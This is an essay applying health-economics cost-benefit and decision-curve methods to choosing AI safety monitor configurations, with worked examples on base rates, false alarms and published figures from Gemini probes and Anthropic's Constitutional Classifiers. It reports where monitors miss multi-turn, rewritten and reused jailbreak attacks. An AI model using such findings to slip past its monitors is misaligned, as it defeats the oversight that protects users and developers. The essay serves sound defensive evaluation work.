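# Valuing AI safety monitors when error costs and base rates are uncertain

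## The decision, and why health economics has methods for it

A safety monitor is a system that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activations for harmful behaviour and flags some of them for a response. Developers run monitors because people keep finding prompts that get safety-trained models to produce harmful content they should refuse. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) treats the monitor as a second layer of defence behind safety training.

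Monitors vary widely in price. An activation probe is a small classifier that runs on numbers the model has already computed while processing a prompt, so it costs almost nothing extra. A second language model that judges every conversation can double the cost of the service, according to Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their work informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on Gemini. When a monitor flags a request, the system may refuse it, pass it to a more expensive classifier, or queue it for human review. Companies that monitor their own internal AI agents often use human review, and the reviewers read the transcripts after the agent has acted, as GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains.

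A developer therefore chooses a configuration that sets which monitors run, at what thresholds, and what happens after a flag. Running no monitor is one of the options. The choice is hard because the developer rarely knows how often the harmful behaviour occurs, or what a missed case or a false alarm costs. Health systems face a similar choice when they decide whether to pay for a new treatment or test. Health technology assessment, the field that advises them, has a method for working out which unknowns matter to the decision and whether measuring them is worth the cost.

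### Four outcomes and two rates

The unit of analysis is one session, meaning one conversation or one agent run. Each session is either harmful or harmless, and the monitor either flags it or does not.

| | Flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful session** | Caught event (true positive) | Missed event (false negative) |
| **Harmless session** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct pass (true negative) |

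Two rates describe how good the monitor is. Sensitivity, which engineers also call recall or the catch rate, is the share of harmful sessions that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. A false-alarm rate of 0.5% means that the monitor flags 0.5% of harmless sessions, not that 0.5% of its flags are wrong.

Most monitors produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues reported results for one probe design under two rules for setting the threshold. Under one rule, the probe missed 8.6% of short attack prompts and flagged 0.7% of ordinary benign ones. Under the stricter rule, it missed 16.7% and flagged 0.2%.

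### Why most flags are false when harm is rare

Suppose 10 sessions in every million are harmful, and a monitor has 90% sensitivity and a 0.5% false-alarm rate. In a million sessions, it catches 9 of the 10 harmful ones and also flags about 5,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. About 0.18% of its flags are therefore correct.

In general, with sensitivity *s*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *π* (the share of sessions that are harmful), the share of flags that are right is

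*sπ* / (*sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

The same monitor looks completely different as the base rate changes:

| Harmful sessions per million | Caught events | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 450,000 | 2,500 | 99.4% |
| 80,000 | 72,000 | 4,600 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 4,995 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | 5,000 | 0.18% |

The top row matters because benchmarks tend to have a similar mix of harmful and harmless cases. The main set of multi-step attacks that Pramod and colleagues built has 582 harmful transcripts and 583 harmless ones. They decline to report F1, a popular score that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right, because it changes with the mix of cases. For the monitor above, F1 falls from 0.94 in the top row to 0.004 in the bottom one, though the monitor is the same. Most flags can be wrong even when harmful cases are not extremely rare.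 *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can foresee unethical actions, gives the example of a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate. When 8% of queries are malicious, only 44% of its flags are right.

Better engineering can reduce false alarms, but it may not reduce them enough. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reported a system that flags 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. When harm is very rare, nearly every flag is a false alarm, so the flag rate and the false-alarm rate are almost equal. If a monitor with a 0.05% false-alarm rate kept 90% sensitivity at 10 harmful sessions per million, about 9 of every 509 flags would be right. For half its flags to be right, the developer would have to cut false alarms to about nine per million sessions.

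Doctors have long known about this problem. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) examines it in predictions of violent crime and cites the statisticians Altman and Bland, who showed that even sensitive and specific tests do poorly in this respect when screening for rare conditions.

A monitor can still be worth running when few of its flags are correct. If a reviewer needs two minutes per flag, 5,000 false alarms take about 167 hours, or 18 to 19 hours for each harmful session found. That might be worthwhile if the harm is an attempted theft of model weights, but less so if each flag also locks a paying customer out of an account. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) makes the equivalent point for medicine, that a prediction model does better than treating nobody when the event rate among the patients it selects exceeds the decision threshold. This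 threshold is the level of risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. The monitor here breaks even when catching one harmful session is worth about 556 false alarms, before counting the cost of running the monitor.

### What accuracy scores leave out

The developer is therefore unsure how good the monitor is, how common the harmful behaviour is, and what each kind of error costs. Each of these questions needs different evidence, and most published work on monitors is about the first.

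Even a monitor's sensitivity is uncertain, because it depends on which kinds of attack real attackers use. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study missed 8.6% of short attacks, 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that an automated attacker had rewritten. Pramod and colleagues count a flag only if it comes after the agent's first harmful commitment and before the harmful goal is complete, since nobody can recall stolen data. By that measure, all the monitors they tested did poorly on the multi-step attacks. GovAI also identifies a gap in what companies disclose about internal monitoring. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those transcripts get through later filters to a human reviewer.

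Even if all of this were known exactly, it would not settle which setting to use. An alternative to the monitor above is a stricter setting with 70% sensitivity and a 0.05% false-alarm rate. At 10 harmful sessions per million, the looser setting catches 2 more of them and adds about 4,500 false alarms, so it is better only if catching one harmful session is worth accepting more than about 2,250 false alarms. At 1,000 harmful sessions per million, it catches 200 more for about the same number of extra false alarms, and the break-even ratio drops to about 22. The better setting therefore depends on the base rate and the error costs, and testing the monitor measures neither.

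Ranking configurations by accuracy, the share of sessions classified correctly, would mislead a developer into switching the monitor off. At 10 harmful sessions per million, the looser setting is 99.5% accurate, while having no monitor is 99.999% accurate because only the 10 harmful sessions count as errors.

A monitor's value can depend heavily on what happens after it raises a flag. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, studied monitors that predict when an AI agent is about to fail at a task, so that the system can restart it. They showed that a monitor with a fixed accuracy of 90% can lower the success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35, depending only on how often the fresh attempt succeeds. To reproduce that range, suppose that half of 100 attempts are heading for failure and that the monitor is right about 90% of each half. It restarts 45 failing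 attempts and 5 good ones. If fresh attempts never succeed, the system loses the 5 good ones. If 80% of them succeed, it rescues 36 failing attempts and loses 1 good one, for a net gain of 35. Similarly, when a safety monitor raises a false alarm on a harmless session, the loss depends on the response.

Developers have to set thresholds, and the rules they use imply a relative cost for missed harms and false alarms, whether or not anyone intended one. *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models* makes this argument about accuracy: people who compare models by it have implicitly chosen a cost parameter. The same applies to the Youden index, the sum of sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate), which *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses to set thresholds for guardrail classifiers. The index trades one percentage point of sensitivity for one percentage point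 of false alarms. At 10 harmful sessions per million, a point of sensitivity is a tenth of one harmful session, and a point of false alarms is 10,000 harmless ones. The rule therefore implies that one catch is worth 100,000 false alarms. That may be right for some harms, but developers who set thresholds this way have not had to justify the number.

The Gemini work comes closer to an explicit judgment. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms over ordinary prompts, 5 on missed attacks and 2 on false alarms over harmless prompts that resemble attacks. They explain that attacks are very rare and that they almost never want to block an ordinary user. They first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but raised it after seeing extremely high miss rates. If the base rate were 10 attacks per million prompts (an illustration,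 not Google's figure), catching one attack would have been worth about 2,000 ordinary false alarms under the old weight and about 10,000 under the new one. The change was sensible, but the weights combine the base rate and the error costs, so an outsider who disagrees with them cannot tell which of the two to dispute.

Another common approach is to fix a budget for false alarms or running costs and catch as much as possible within it. Pramod and colleagues cap the false-alarm rate at 10%, and *Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* searches for the best combination of monitors under an average budget, taking the monitors' performance and cost as given. This is useful once someone has set the budget, but the right size for it again depends on base rates and costs. A 10% cap, for example, would allow 100,000 false alarms in a million harmless sessions.

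### How health systems came to price evidence

*Defining early health technology assessment* (Goodman, 2025) traces health technology assessment to a wider practice of technology assessment that began in the United States in the 1960s and early 1970s. It usually serves a payer, such as a national health service, that must decide whether to fund a treatment when the trials are few, old or from another country. If the payer refuses a treatment that works, patients go without its benefits.

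Among health interventions, screening programmes are the most similar to monitors. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* explains that economists often study screening for rare conditions because it places a small burden on everyone and brings a large benefit to the few people it identifies. A monitor that reads every session distributes burdens and benefits in the same way.

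The payer must decide what to fund on today's evidence and whether to pay for more evidence. *Assessing the potential of HTA to inform resource allocation decisions*, a study of Malawi, points out that research uses money that could have gone to care. Saying "more research is needed" is therefore a claim about value for money, and value-of-information analysis estimates that value. A decision made under uncertainty may be wrong, and *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* describes the expected cost of that uncertainty as depending on the probability and consequences of a wrong decision. That cost is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), the most that anyone should pay to remove the uncertainty entirely. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the most that anyone should pay to remove the uncertainty about one unknown or one group of unknowns.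 Learning the value of an input is worth nothing to the decision if no plausible value would change the choice, however uncertain the input is.

The idea is older than its use in medicine. *Decision frameworks for restoration & adaptation investment*, a paper about the Great Barrier Reef, traces it to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's work on statistical decision theory at Harvard in 1961. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard argued that how much an uncertainty matters to a decision-maker depends on the consequences as well as the probabilities. Engineers applied such methods in hydrology and radiation safety, according to *Investing in new technology*, a paper on PET scanning.

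*Economic evaluation of surgical insertion of ventilation tubes* notes that Karl Claxton, an economist at the University of York, brought the approach into health economics. Claxton's *The irrelevance of inference* (1999) argues that a payer should choose the option with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. Uncertainty matters for a separate decision, whether to gather more evidence. This reasoning applies fairly directly to monitors. A developer need not wait for proof that one configuration beats another before choosing it, but should ask what a mistake would cost and whether a study could prevent it.

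Uptake in health has been uneven. The University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions* points to pilot studies, funding from NICE, the body that advises the health service in England, and work on research priorities in the United States. Yet Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, found that funders still set most research priorities by consensus among experts and other interested parties. In 2020 a task force of ISPOR, the professional society for health economics and outcomes research, published two guides to good practice, an introduction for decision-makers and detailed methods for analysts (ISPOR, 2020). The methods guide covers EVPI, EVPPI, the expected value of sample information (EVSI, what the imperfect data from one particular study are worth) and the expected net benefit of sampling, which subtracts the study's cost.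 Such analyses are now fairly routine. For example, *Cost-effectiveness of early intervention in psychosis in Latin America* ran a model of Chilean services 5,000 times with varying inputs, then used EVPI and EVPPI to find which inputs most affected the decision.

### How far the method has reached AI monitors

As of early December 2026, no AI laboratory appears to have published an EVPPI analysis of a safety monitor, though one may have done so privately. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, judged that best practices and validated methods were still at an early stage for monitoring AI systems after deployment, which is a broader subject than safety monitors.

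The phrase "value of information" appears in AI research, sometimes with another meaning. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), it means the value of an AI's signal to the person using it, which is closer to the value of having a monitor than to the value of learning the base rate. *HB-PVI* (2026) uses EVSI in the health economists' sense, but for a classifier that recognises human activities. The system buys another labelled example only if the expected gain exceeds the price of the label.

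The closest work comes from business. Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, uses EVPI as a ceiling on what a company should spend to test an AI application, and EVSI to value a particular test. All his cases are synthetic. In one, an AI system issues refunds and human reviewers check a sample of its actions. At 300 cases a day, the expected loss is acceptable without review. At 1,644 a day, the reviewers would have to stop about 75% of unsafe actions to keep the loss acceptable, but they stop only about 31%. Srivastava requires live evidence before he credits the reviewers with any catch rate, but he does not test the share of actions that are unsafe (1%) or the loss from each one that gets through ($200). These are the base rate and the cost of a miss, and an EVPPI analysis would estimate the value of learning them.

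## Writing down the net benefit of each configuration

A developer needs five numbers to value a monitor. Srivastava's refund example gives three of them: how often an action is unsafe, what each unsafe action costs, and what share of unsafe actions the reviewers stop. The other two are the cost of a false alarm and the cost of running the monitor.

Begin with no monitor. If *N* sessions in every million are harmful and each one costs *L*, the expected loss is *N* × *L*. Now suppose that a monitor catches a share *s* of the harmful sessions, and that the response to a flag averts a share *r* of the loss in each of them. The monitor then saves *N* × *s* × *r* × *L*. Against that saving, the developer pays *c* for each of *F* false alarms, and *K* to run the monitor over the million sessions. Therefore

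net benefit = *N* × *s* × *r* × *L* − *F* × *c* − *K*.

Running no monitor has a net benefit of zero, so the developer should run none if every available monitor has a negative net benefit. The loss can include harm to outsiders as well as to the developer. The formula ignores the cost of reviewing correct flags, which is trivial when there are only about ten in a million sessions.

### What the inputs have to measure

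The share of the loss averted, *r*, depends on the response as well as on the monitor. On the multi-step attacks in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of harmful transcripts, but only 14% to 50% of transcripts got their first flag between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harm. Nearly all the other flags came before that interval, so these figures don't determine *r*. An early flag averts the harm if the system blocks the session, but it averts nothing if a human reviewer sees only innocent-looking preparation and lets the session continue.

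Developers also need a rule for counting flags on sessions in which the model refuses. Pramod and colleagues built transcripts in which the agent refuses at the point where it would first have done something harmful, and they count a flag on these as a false alarm. Monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts on most of the models tested. These flags are also false alarms under the net-benefit formula, since there was no loss to avert. A developer who wants to find and ban malicious users might value them, but would have to add that value separately.

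False alarms have to be counted per session, though many monitors score every step. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that if each of 10 steps in a harmless session has an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm, 40% of harmless sessions will contain at least one. By the same reasoning, a monitor that should raise at most 500 false alarms per million sessions can flag only about one in 40,000 harmless steps if each session has 20 steps.

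The catch rate and the false-alarm count must also come from the same threshold. Developers often summarise a monitor by its AUROC, the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, but this measure averages over all thresholds. One of Gao's monitors for a tool-using agent had an AUROC of 0.92, yet at the threshold chosen for a 5% false-alarm budget it caught none of the 38 test cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Two other monitors, with thresholds chosen for a 10% budget, had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data. The formula should therefore use the false-alarm rate measured on fresh data rather than the target rate.

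Measuring low rates takes a lot of data. Gao calculates that a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to set a threshold that keeps false alarms under 5% with 95% confidence. The same calculation gives 598 cases for a limit of 0.5% and about 6,000 for a limit of 0.05%.

Running costs are easier to estimate. *StepShield* (2026), which studies when monitors should intervene on misbehaving agents, estimates that a language-model judge costs $0.0003 per step. At 50 steps per session, that is $15,000 per million sessions. In the paper's tests, a free rule-based filter handled 74% of steps without calling the judge, which would reduce the cost to about $3,900.

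### Light and Strict

A developer is choosing between a monitor called Light, which flags sparingly, and one called Strict, which flags much more freely. Strict has the same 90% sensitivity and 0.5% false-alarm rate as the monitor in the earlier base-rate examples. The developer knows how both monitors perform but is unsure about three other inputs, each with two equally likely values. The figures are invented and, where applicable, given per million sessions.

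| Uncertain input | Low value | High value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions per million | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Cost of a miss | $4,000 | $36,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of a false alarm | $5 | $15 | $10 |

The three inputs are independent, so learning one would not help the developer guess the others. A catch prevents the whole loss, so *r* = 1. With no monitor, the expected loss is 10 × $20,000, or $200,000 per million sessions.

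| | Light | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful sessions caught | 60% | 90% |
| False alarms | 500 | 5,000 |
| Expected loss averted | $120,000 | $180,000 |
| Expected cost of false alarms | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Running cost | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| **Expected net benefit** | **$113,000** | **$110,000** |

Both monitors are much better than no monitor, and Light's net benefit is $3,000 higher than Strict's. Strict averts $60,000 more in losses but costs $63,000 more in false alarms and computing. Strict would become the better choice if the average cost of a miss rose only slightly, from $20,000 to just over $21,000.

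Multiplying the averages together is valid only because the inputs are independent. If harmful sessions were always most common when they were also most costly, the developer might face either 5 sessions at $4,000 each or 15 at $36,000 each. Every input would have the same average as before, but the average loss without a monitor would rise to $280,000, and Strict would have a higher net benefit than Light ($182,000 versus $161,000).

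The net benefit also depends on how much of the loss the response averts in each caught session. If it averted only half, Light would be worth $53,000 and Strict $20,000. Strict would be worse than no monitor if the response averted less than 39% of the loss. The threshold for Light is about 6%, because its costs are so low.

These figures leave out the one-time cost of building a monitor. *Doomed from the Start* (2026), a paper on probes that stop failing agent runs early, divides that cost by the net saving per run to find how many runs the monitor needs to pay for itself. If Light cost $500,000 to build, it would pay for itself after about 4.4 million sessions, so building it would be a net loss for a developer who expects to replace the model before then.

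### How many false alarms a monitor can afford

Setting the net benefit to zero and solving for the number of false alarms gives the break-even point:

*F*\* = (*N* × *s* × *r* × *L* − *K*) / *c*.

Dividing this by the number of harmless sessions turns it into a break-even false-alarm rate. If the running cost is negligible, the rate simplifies to

*f*\* = *π* / (1 − *π*) × *s* × *r* × *L* / *c*,

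where *π* is again the base rate. The affordable rate rises with the base rate, the catch rate and the cost of a miss, and falls as false alarms get more expensive.

At the average values, Light would be worse than no monitor if it raised more than 11,800 false alarms per million sessions (about 1.2%), and Strict would be worse if it raised more than 16,000 (1.6%). Both are well below these limits. But Strict is better than Light only if it raises fewer than 4,700 false alarms, and it raises 5,000. The useful break-even point is therefore the one against the best alternative, which is not always "no monitor".

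Robotics offers a detailed worked case. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied monitors that predict when a simulated robot arm is about to fail at a task. When the monitor raises an alarm, the system stops the attempt, resets the scene and tries again. Stopping a doomed attempt early saves time, but stopping a good one wastes a reset and requires a fresh attempt. Their break-even false-alarm rate is

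*f*\* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *d* × *c*ₜ × (*T* − *t*) / (*Δ* + *C*).

*p* is the share of attempts that fail, *d* is the share of failures on which the monitor raises an alarm, and *c*ₜ is the cost of one time step. *T* is how long a failing attempt would have lasted and *t* is when the alarm comes, so the numerator measures the time saved. The denominator is the cost of a false alarm. *C* is the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start without a monitor, and *Δ* is the cost of a reset minus the time the interrupted attempt would still have taken. This is the simplified formula above, with loss measured as time.

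In one of the two main tests, 13.7% of attempts failed. The monitor caught 88% of the failures, at step 133 of 220 on average. Each catch saved 87 steps, the equivalent of about 0.09 resets, while each false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets. The monitor would therefore break even at a false-alarm rate of 1.01%. Its actual rate was 7.25%, although its designers had chosen the threshold to give 5%. Using it took the equivalent of 0.08 more resets per completed task than ignoring it. Even an ideal detector that spotted every failure at the first step would have broken even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3% across the two tests.

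Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied five of the usual measures of detection and timing to 15 pairings of a monitor with a test set. The monitors passed in 61 of the 75 verdicts, but in all 15 pairings, acting on the alarms cost at least as much as never intervening. This is partly because every failure in the data was an attempt that ran out of time. A score that only counted elapsed steps could separate failures from successes perfectly, but it would have been useless for deciding when to stop.

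The comparison also depends on the choice of baseline. Five of the 15 pairings beat a system that raised alarms at random at the same rate, but so did a decoy monitor whose scores the researchers had deliberately reversed. When they chose thresholds to minimise cost instead of to hit a false-alarm target, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on the test data.

The tallies come from overlapping tests in simulation, so they do not show how often detection scores mislead in general. One type of monitor did have a lower cost than never intervening in three of six tests on weaker controllers, which failed more often. Responding to alarms with a scripted recovery move instead of a full reset cut the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but even then no monitor clearly beat never intervening in the two main tests.

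The 2.0% to 3.3% ceiling should not be applied to chatbots or software agents. A missed robot failure wastes at most about 0.23 resets, much less than a false alarm does. In the Light and Strict example, a miss costs 2,000 times as much as a false alarm, but harmful sessions are almost 14,000 times rarer than the robot's failures. The ceilings happen to look similar because these two differences nearly cancel.

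### When reviewing everything is the real alternative

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, did a similar calculation for a language model. He imagined a system that drafts replies to customers and sometimes addresses them to the wrong person. A monitor reads features of the model's internal activations, and a senior employee checks the drafts it flags. He assumed that 2% of queries produce an error, that an error reaching a customer costs $50, and that a false alarm costs $0.42, or about 30 seconds of the employee's time. His expected cost per query is

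*π* × (1 − *s*) × *L* + (1 − *π*) × *f* × *c*.

This is the loss that remains with the monitor in place, so the configuration with the lowest cost also has the highest net benefit. The calculation omits running costs and assumes that the response averts the whole loss. Without a monitor, errors cost $1,000 per 1,000 queries. The best configuration cut this by 99.1%, to $8.96, and would have been worthwhile even if an error cost as little as $0.05.

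The baseline overstates the monitor's value. Under the same assumptions, the employee could check every draft for about $412 per 1,000 queries, since the only cost would be $0.42 for each of the 980 correct drafts. A sensible company without a monitor would do that, so the monitor is worth about $403 per 1,000 queries instead of $991. Flagging everything would not make sense for Light and Strict, because it would cost about $10 million per million sessions to avert an expected loss of $200,000.

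The monitor's task was also very easy. Munigety tested it on GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, using sentences built from templates, and the monitor's features separated the two kinds of case perfectly in these tests. When a monitor rarely makes mistakes, their costs have little effect on which threshold is best. His preferred configuration remained the best at error rates from 0.5% to 10%, and a combination with a second monitor did better only at 20%.

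With his costs, the limit on the false-alarm rate would be much tighter if errors were as rare as harmful sessions are in the Light and Strict example. At 10 errors per million queries, a monitor that caught 99% of them would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate were below 0.12%. At a lower threshold, Munigety's monitor had a false-alarm rate of 1% on familiar sentences and 4% on reworded ones, both above that limit.

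### The cost ratio behind Google DeepMind's thresholds

For their Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5. These weights can be converted into a cost ratio in a few steps.

The third weight, on harmless prompts that resemble attacks, had no effect on the threshold because the data they used to set it contained no such prompts. So they were minimising

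50 × *f* + 5 × (1 − *s*).

A developer who wants to minimise the expected loss per prompt, and whose response averts the whole loss, would minimise

(1 − *π*) × *c* × *f* + *π* × *L* × (1 − *s*).

The two rules always pick the same threshold if the two weights are in the same proportion in both. That requires

*L* / *c* = (5 / 50) × (1 − *π*) / *π*.

At 10 attacks per million prompts, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 99,999, which gives the ratio of about 10,000 from the earlier illustration. The implied ratio is very sensitive to the assumed base rate:

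| Attacks per million prompts | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 |

The two sets of published results allow a rough check. When Kramár and colleagues raised the weight on misses from 1 to 5, the selected probe design's miss rate on short attacks fell by 8.1 percentage points, and the share of ordinary prompts it flagged rose by about 0.5 points. With 10 attacks per million prompts, the change adds about 0.8 catches and 4,900 false alarms per million, so it is worthwhile if one catch is worth more than about 6,000 false alarms. The old weights imply a ratio of 2,000 false alarms per catch and the new ones 10,000, so each set led to the threshold that suited its own ratio.

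Stating the ratio explicitly lets people argue about it. A ratio of 10,000 means that if wrongly flagging an ordinary user's prompt costs $10, missing an attack costs $100,000. That may be too low for an attack that takes down a hospital's network and too high for a request that the attacker could have answered with a web search. At a ratio of 10,000 and $10 per false alarm, Strict would have a much higher net benefit than Light.

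### Ruling out options before any cost is known

One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure that matters and better on at least one. The dominated configuration is never the better choice, whatever a miss or a false alarm costs.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Lower values are better in every column.

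| System | Extra computing (last generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 red-team queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production grade | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier evaluates the question and the model's answer together. The two-stage cascade does the same, but first uses a low-compute classifier to select which conversations go to the higher-compute one. The production-grade system replaces the low-compute classifier with a probe. On these figures, the two-stage cascade dominates both the last generation and the exchange classifier, so a developer can drop those two without estimating any costs.

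Neither of the two remaining configurations dominates the other. The production-grade system needs about an eighth of the cascade's compute and did better in red-teaming, where people deliberately try to break the system. But it refuses 0.050% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.036% for the cascade, which is 140 more refusals per million queries. Cunningham and colleagues say the production-grade system achieves the best trade-off, which is a judgement about costs.

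That judgement is plausible, but we can put numbers on it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation raised computing costs by 23.7%. If that increase corresponds to 100 in the table, moving from the cascade to the production-grade system saves about 5.8% of the cost of serving the model. If serving a million queries costs $10,000, the saving is about $580, or roughly $4 for each extra refusal. A developer who thinks a wrongful refusal costs $10 would need the better protection to be worth at least $820 per million queries to justify the move, which is a small amount if a single miss costs thousands.

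The same announcement reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the system Anthropic published a year earlier. The drop is about a third when measured against the last-generation system in the table, which Anthropic rebuilt for the comparison.

Whether one configuration dominates another depends on which columns the table includes and how reliable their figures are. The systems guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the bounty and the target questions between some of the tests. The exchange classifier and the cascade are hard to tell apart on vulnerabilities because their rates are based on counts of only two and five. Red-teamers also needed less time on average to find a serious vulnerability in the cascade than in the exchange classifier, so the cascade would no longer dominate if the table had a column for hours of effort.

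A published comparison may already combine the columns into one score. Kramár and colleagues write that Gemini 2.5 Flash dominates the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage behind a probe. They measure accuracy there by weighted error, so the claim depends on the weights. Used alone, Pro flagged 0.2% of ordinary prompts and Flash 0.3%, while Pro missed 16.0% of short attacks and Flash 8.6%. A developer that loses a lot from each false alarm could reasonably prefer Pro.

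### Why a vulnerability rate is not a miss rate

The middle column of the table cannot go into the net-benefit formula, which uses the share of harmful sessions that the monitor fails to flag. The red-team figure of one vulnerability in 198,000 queries measures something else, so it does not show that the production-grade system catches 99.9995% of attacks.

Cunningham and colleagues count a serious vulnerability when one attack strategy gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They divide the number of such strategies by the number of queries the red-teamers submitted. Those queries include all the failed attempts to find a working strategy, so a less skilled red team would make the system look safer. An attack that gets answers to only three questions does not count, although each answer might be a harmful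 miss.

Reuse matters even more, because someone who has found a working strategy can use it again and share it with others. If half of real attackers used the one known strategy, the monitor might miss half of the harmful sessions while the discovery rate stayed at 0.005 per thousand. The discovery rate indicates how hard it is to find the first working strategy, which is a good reason to prefer one system to another, but it does not give *s*.

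The same paper reports a figure that is closer to a miss rate because its denominator is attacks. On about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe when its threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. To use this figure as a miss rate, a developer would still have to assume that future attackers resemble the red-teamers who produced the recordings.

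### Decision curves

Neither Light nor Strict dominates the other, so the developer needs to know something about costs, though a range may be enough. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced a way to compare medical tests and prediction models over a range of cost ratios.

Decision curve analysis starts from the level of risk at which a patient would choose treatment. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, by Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), uses the example of a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. The doctor's threshold is a 10% risk, or odds of 1 to 9, so the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the general rule that treatment is worthwhile when the expected gain from treating a sick patient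 exceeds the expected loss from treating a healthy one. For a monitor, the threshold is *c* / (*c* + *r* × *L*). If a false alarm costs $10 and a miss costs $20,000, a session is worth flagging when its chance of being harmful is above 0.05%.

The net benefit at a threshold *p* is then

true positives / *n* − (false positives / *n*) × *p* / (1 − *p*),

where *n* is the number of people tested. This is the monitor formula divided by the loss that one catch averts, without the running cost. Its unit is true positives instead of dollars. A net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding 7 sick patients in every 100 with no unnecessary treatment.

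*Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) sets out the procedure. The analyst picks a threshold, counts the true and false positives, calculates the net benefit, and repeats this for a range of thresholds. The analyst then does the same for treating everyone. Treating no one always has a net benefit of zero. Plotting the results gives one curve for each option, and the option with the highest curve at a given threshold is the best choice at that threshold.

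For Light and Strict at 10 harmful sessions per million, the calculation gives these net benefits, in caught events per million sessions:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Light | Strict | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −4.0 | −91.0 | No monitor |
| 100 | 1.0 | −41.0 | Light |
| 500 | 5.0 | −1.0 | Light |
| 1,000 | 5.5 | 4.0 | Light |
| 1,500 | 5.7 | 5.7 | Tie |
| 2,000 | 5.8 | 6.5 | Strict |
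| 10,000 | 6.0 | 8.5 | Strict |

Using no monitor is best when a miss is worth fewer than 83 false alarms, Light is best between 83 and 1,500, and Strict is best above that. Flagging every session becomes best only when a miss is worth about 995,000 false alarms. A developer who is confident that the ratio lies between 200 and 1,000 can choose Light without knowing the exact figure. In the running example, the ratio could be anything from 267 ($4,000 to $15) to 7,200 ($36,000 to $5). That range includes 1,500, so either Light or Strict could be best.

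At a ratio of 2,000, Strict has the higher net benefit in the table, but Light came out ahead in the dollar calculation because the table omits running costs. Vickers and colleagues account for this in their 2019 guide by subtracting a "test harm", the burden of the test itself measured in true positives. Strict's $20,000 running cost equals the loss from one miss, so its net benefit falls from 6.5 to 5.5. Light's falls from 5.75 to 5.65, so Light is ahead again. The correction requires actual dollar amounts as well as the ratio. If a miss cost $200,000 and a false alarm $100, the ratio would still be 2,000, but running costs would barely change the net benefits and Strict would be ahead.

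There is no formula for choosing the range of ratios. Vickers and colleagues (2008) suggested thresholds of 10% to 40% for a prostate biopsy. The 2019 guide, which covers only aggressive cancers, stops at 20% on the grounds that it would be unreasonable to demand a higher risk before a biopsy. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) compares decision curves with Brier curves, which also vary the costs. In Brier curves, the cost of wrongly flagging a harmless case rises steadily with the threshold, while in decision curves it rises faster and faster. The choice of scale can therefore affect how important different parts of a graph look, but not which option is best at a given cost ratio.

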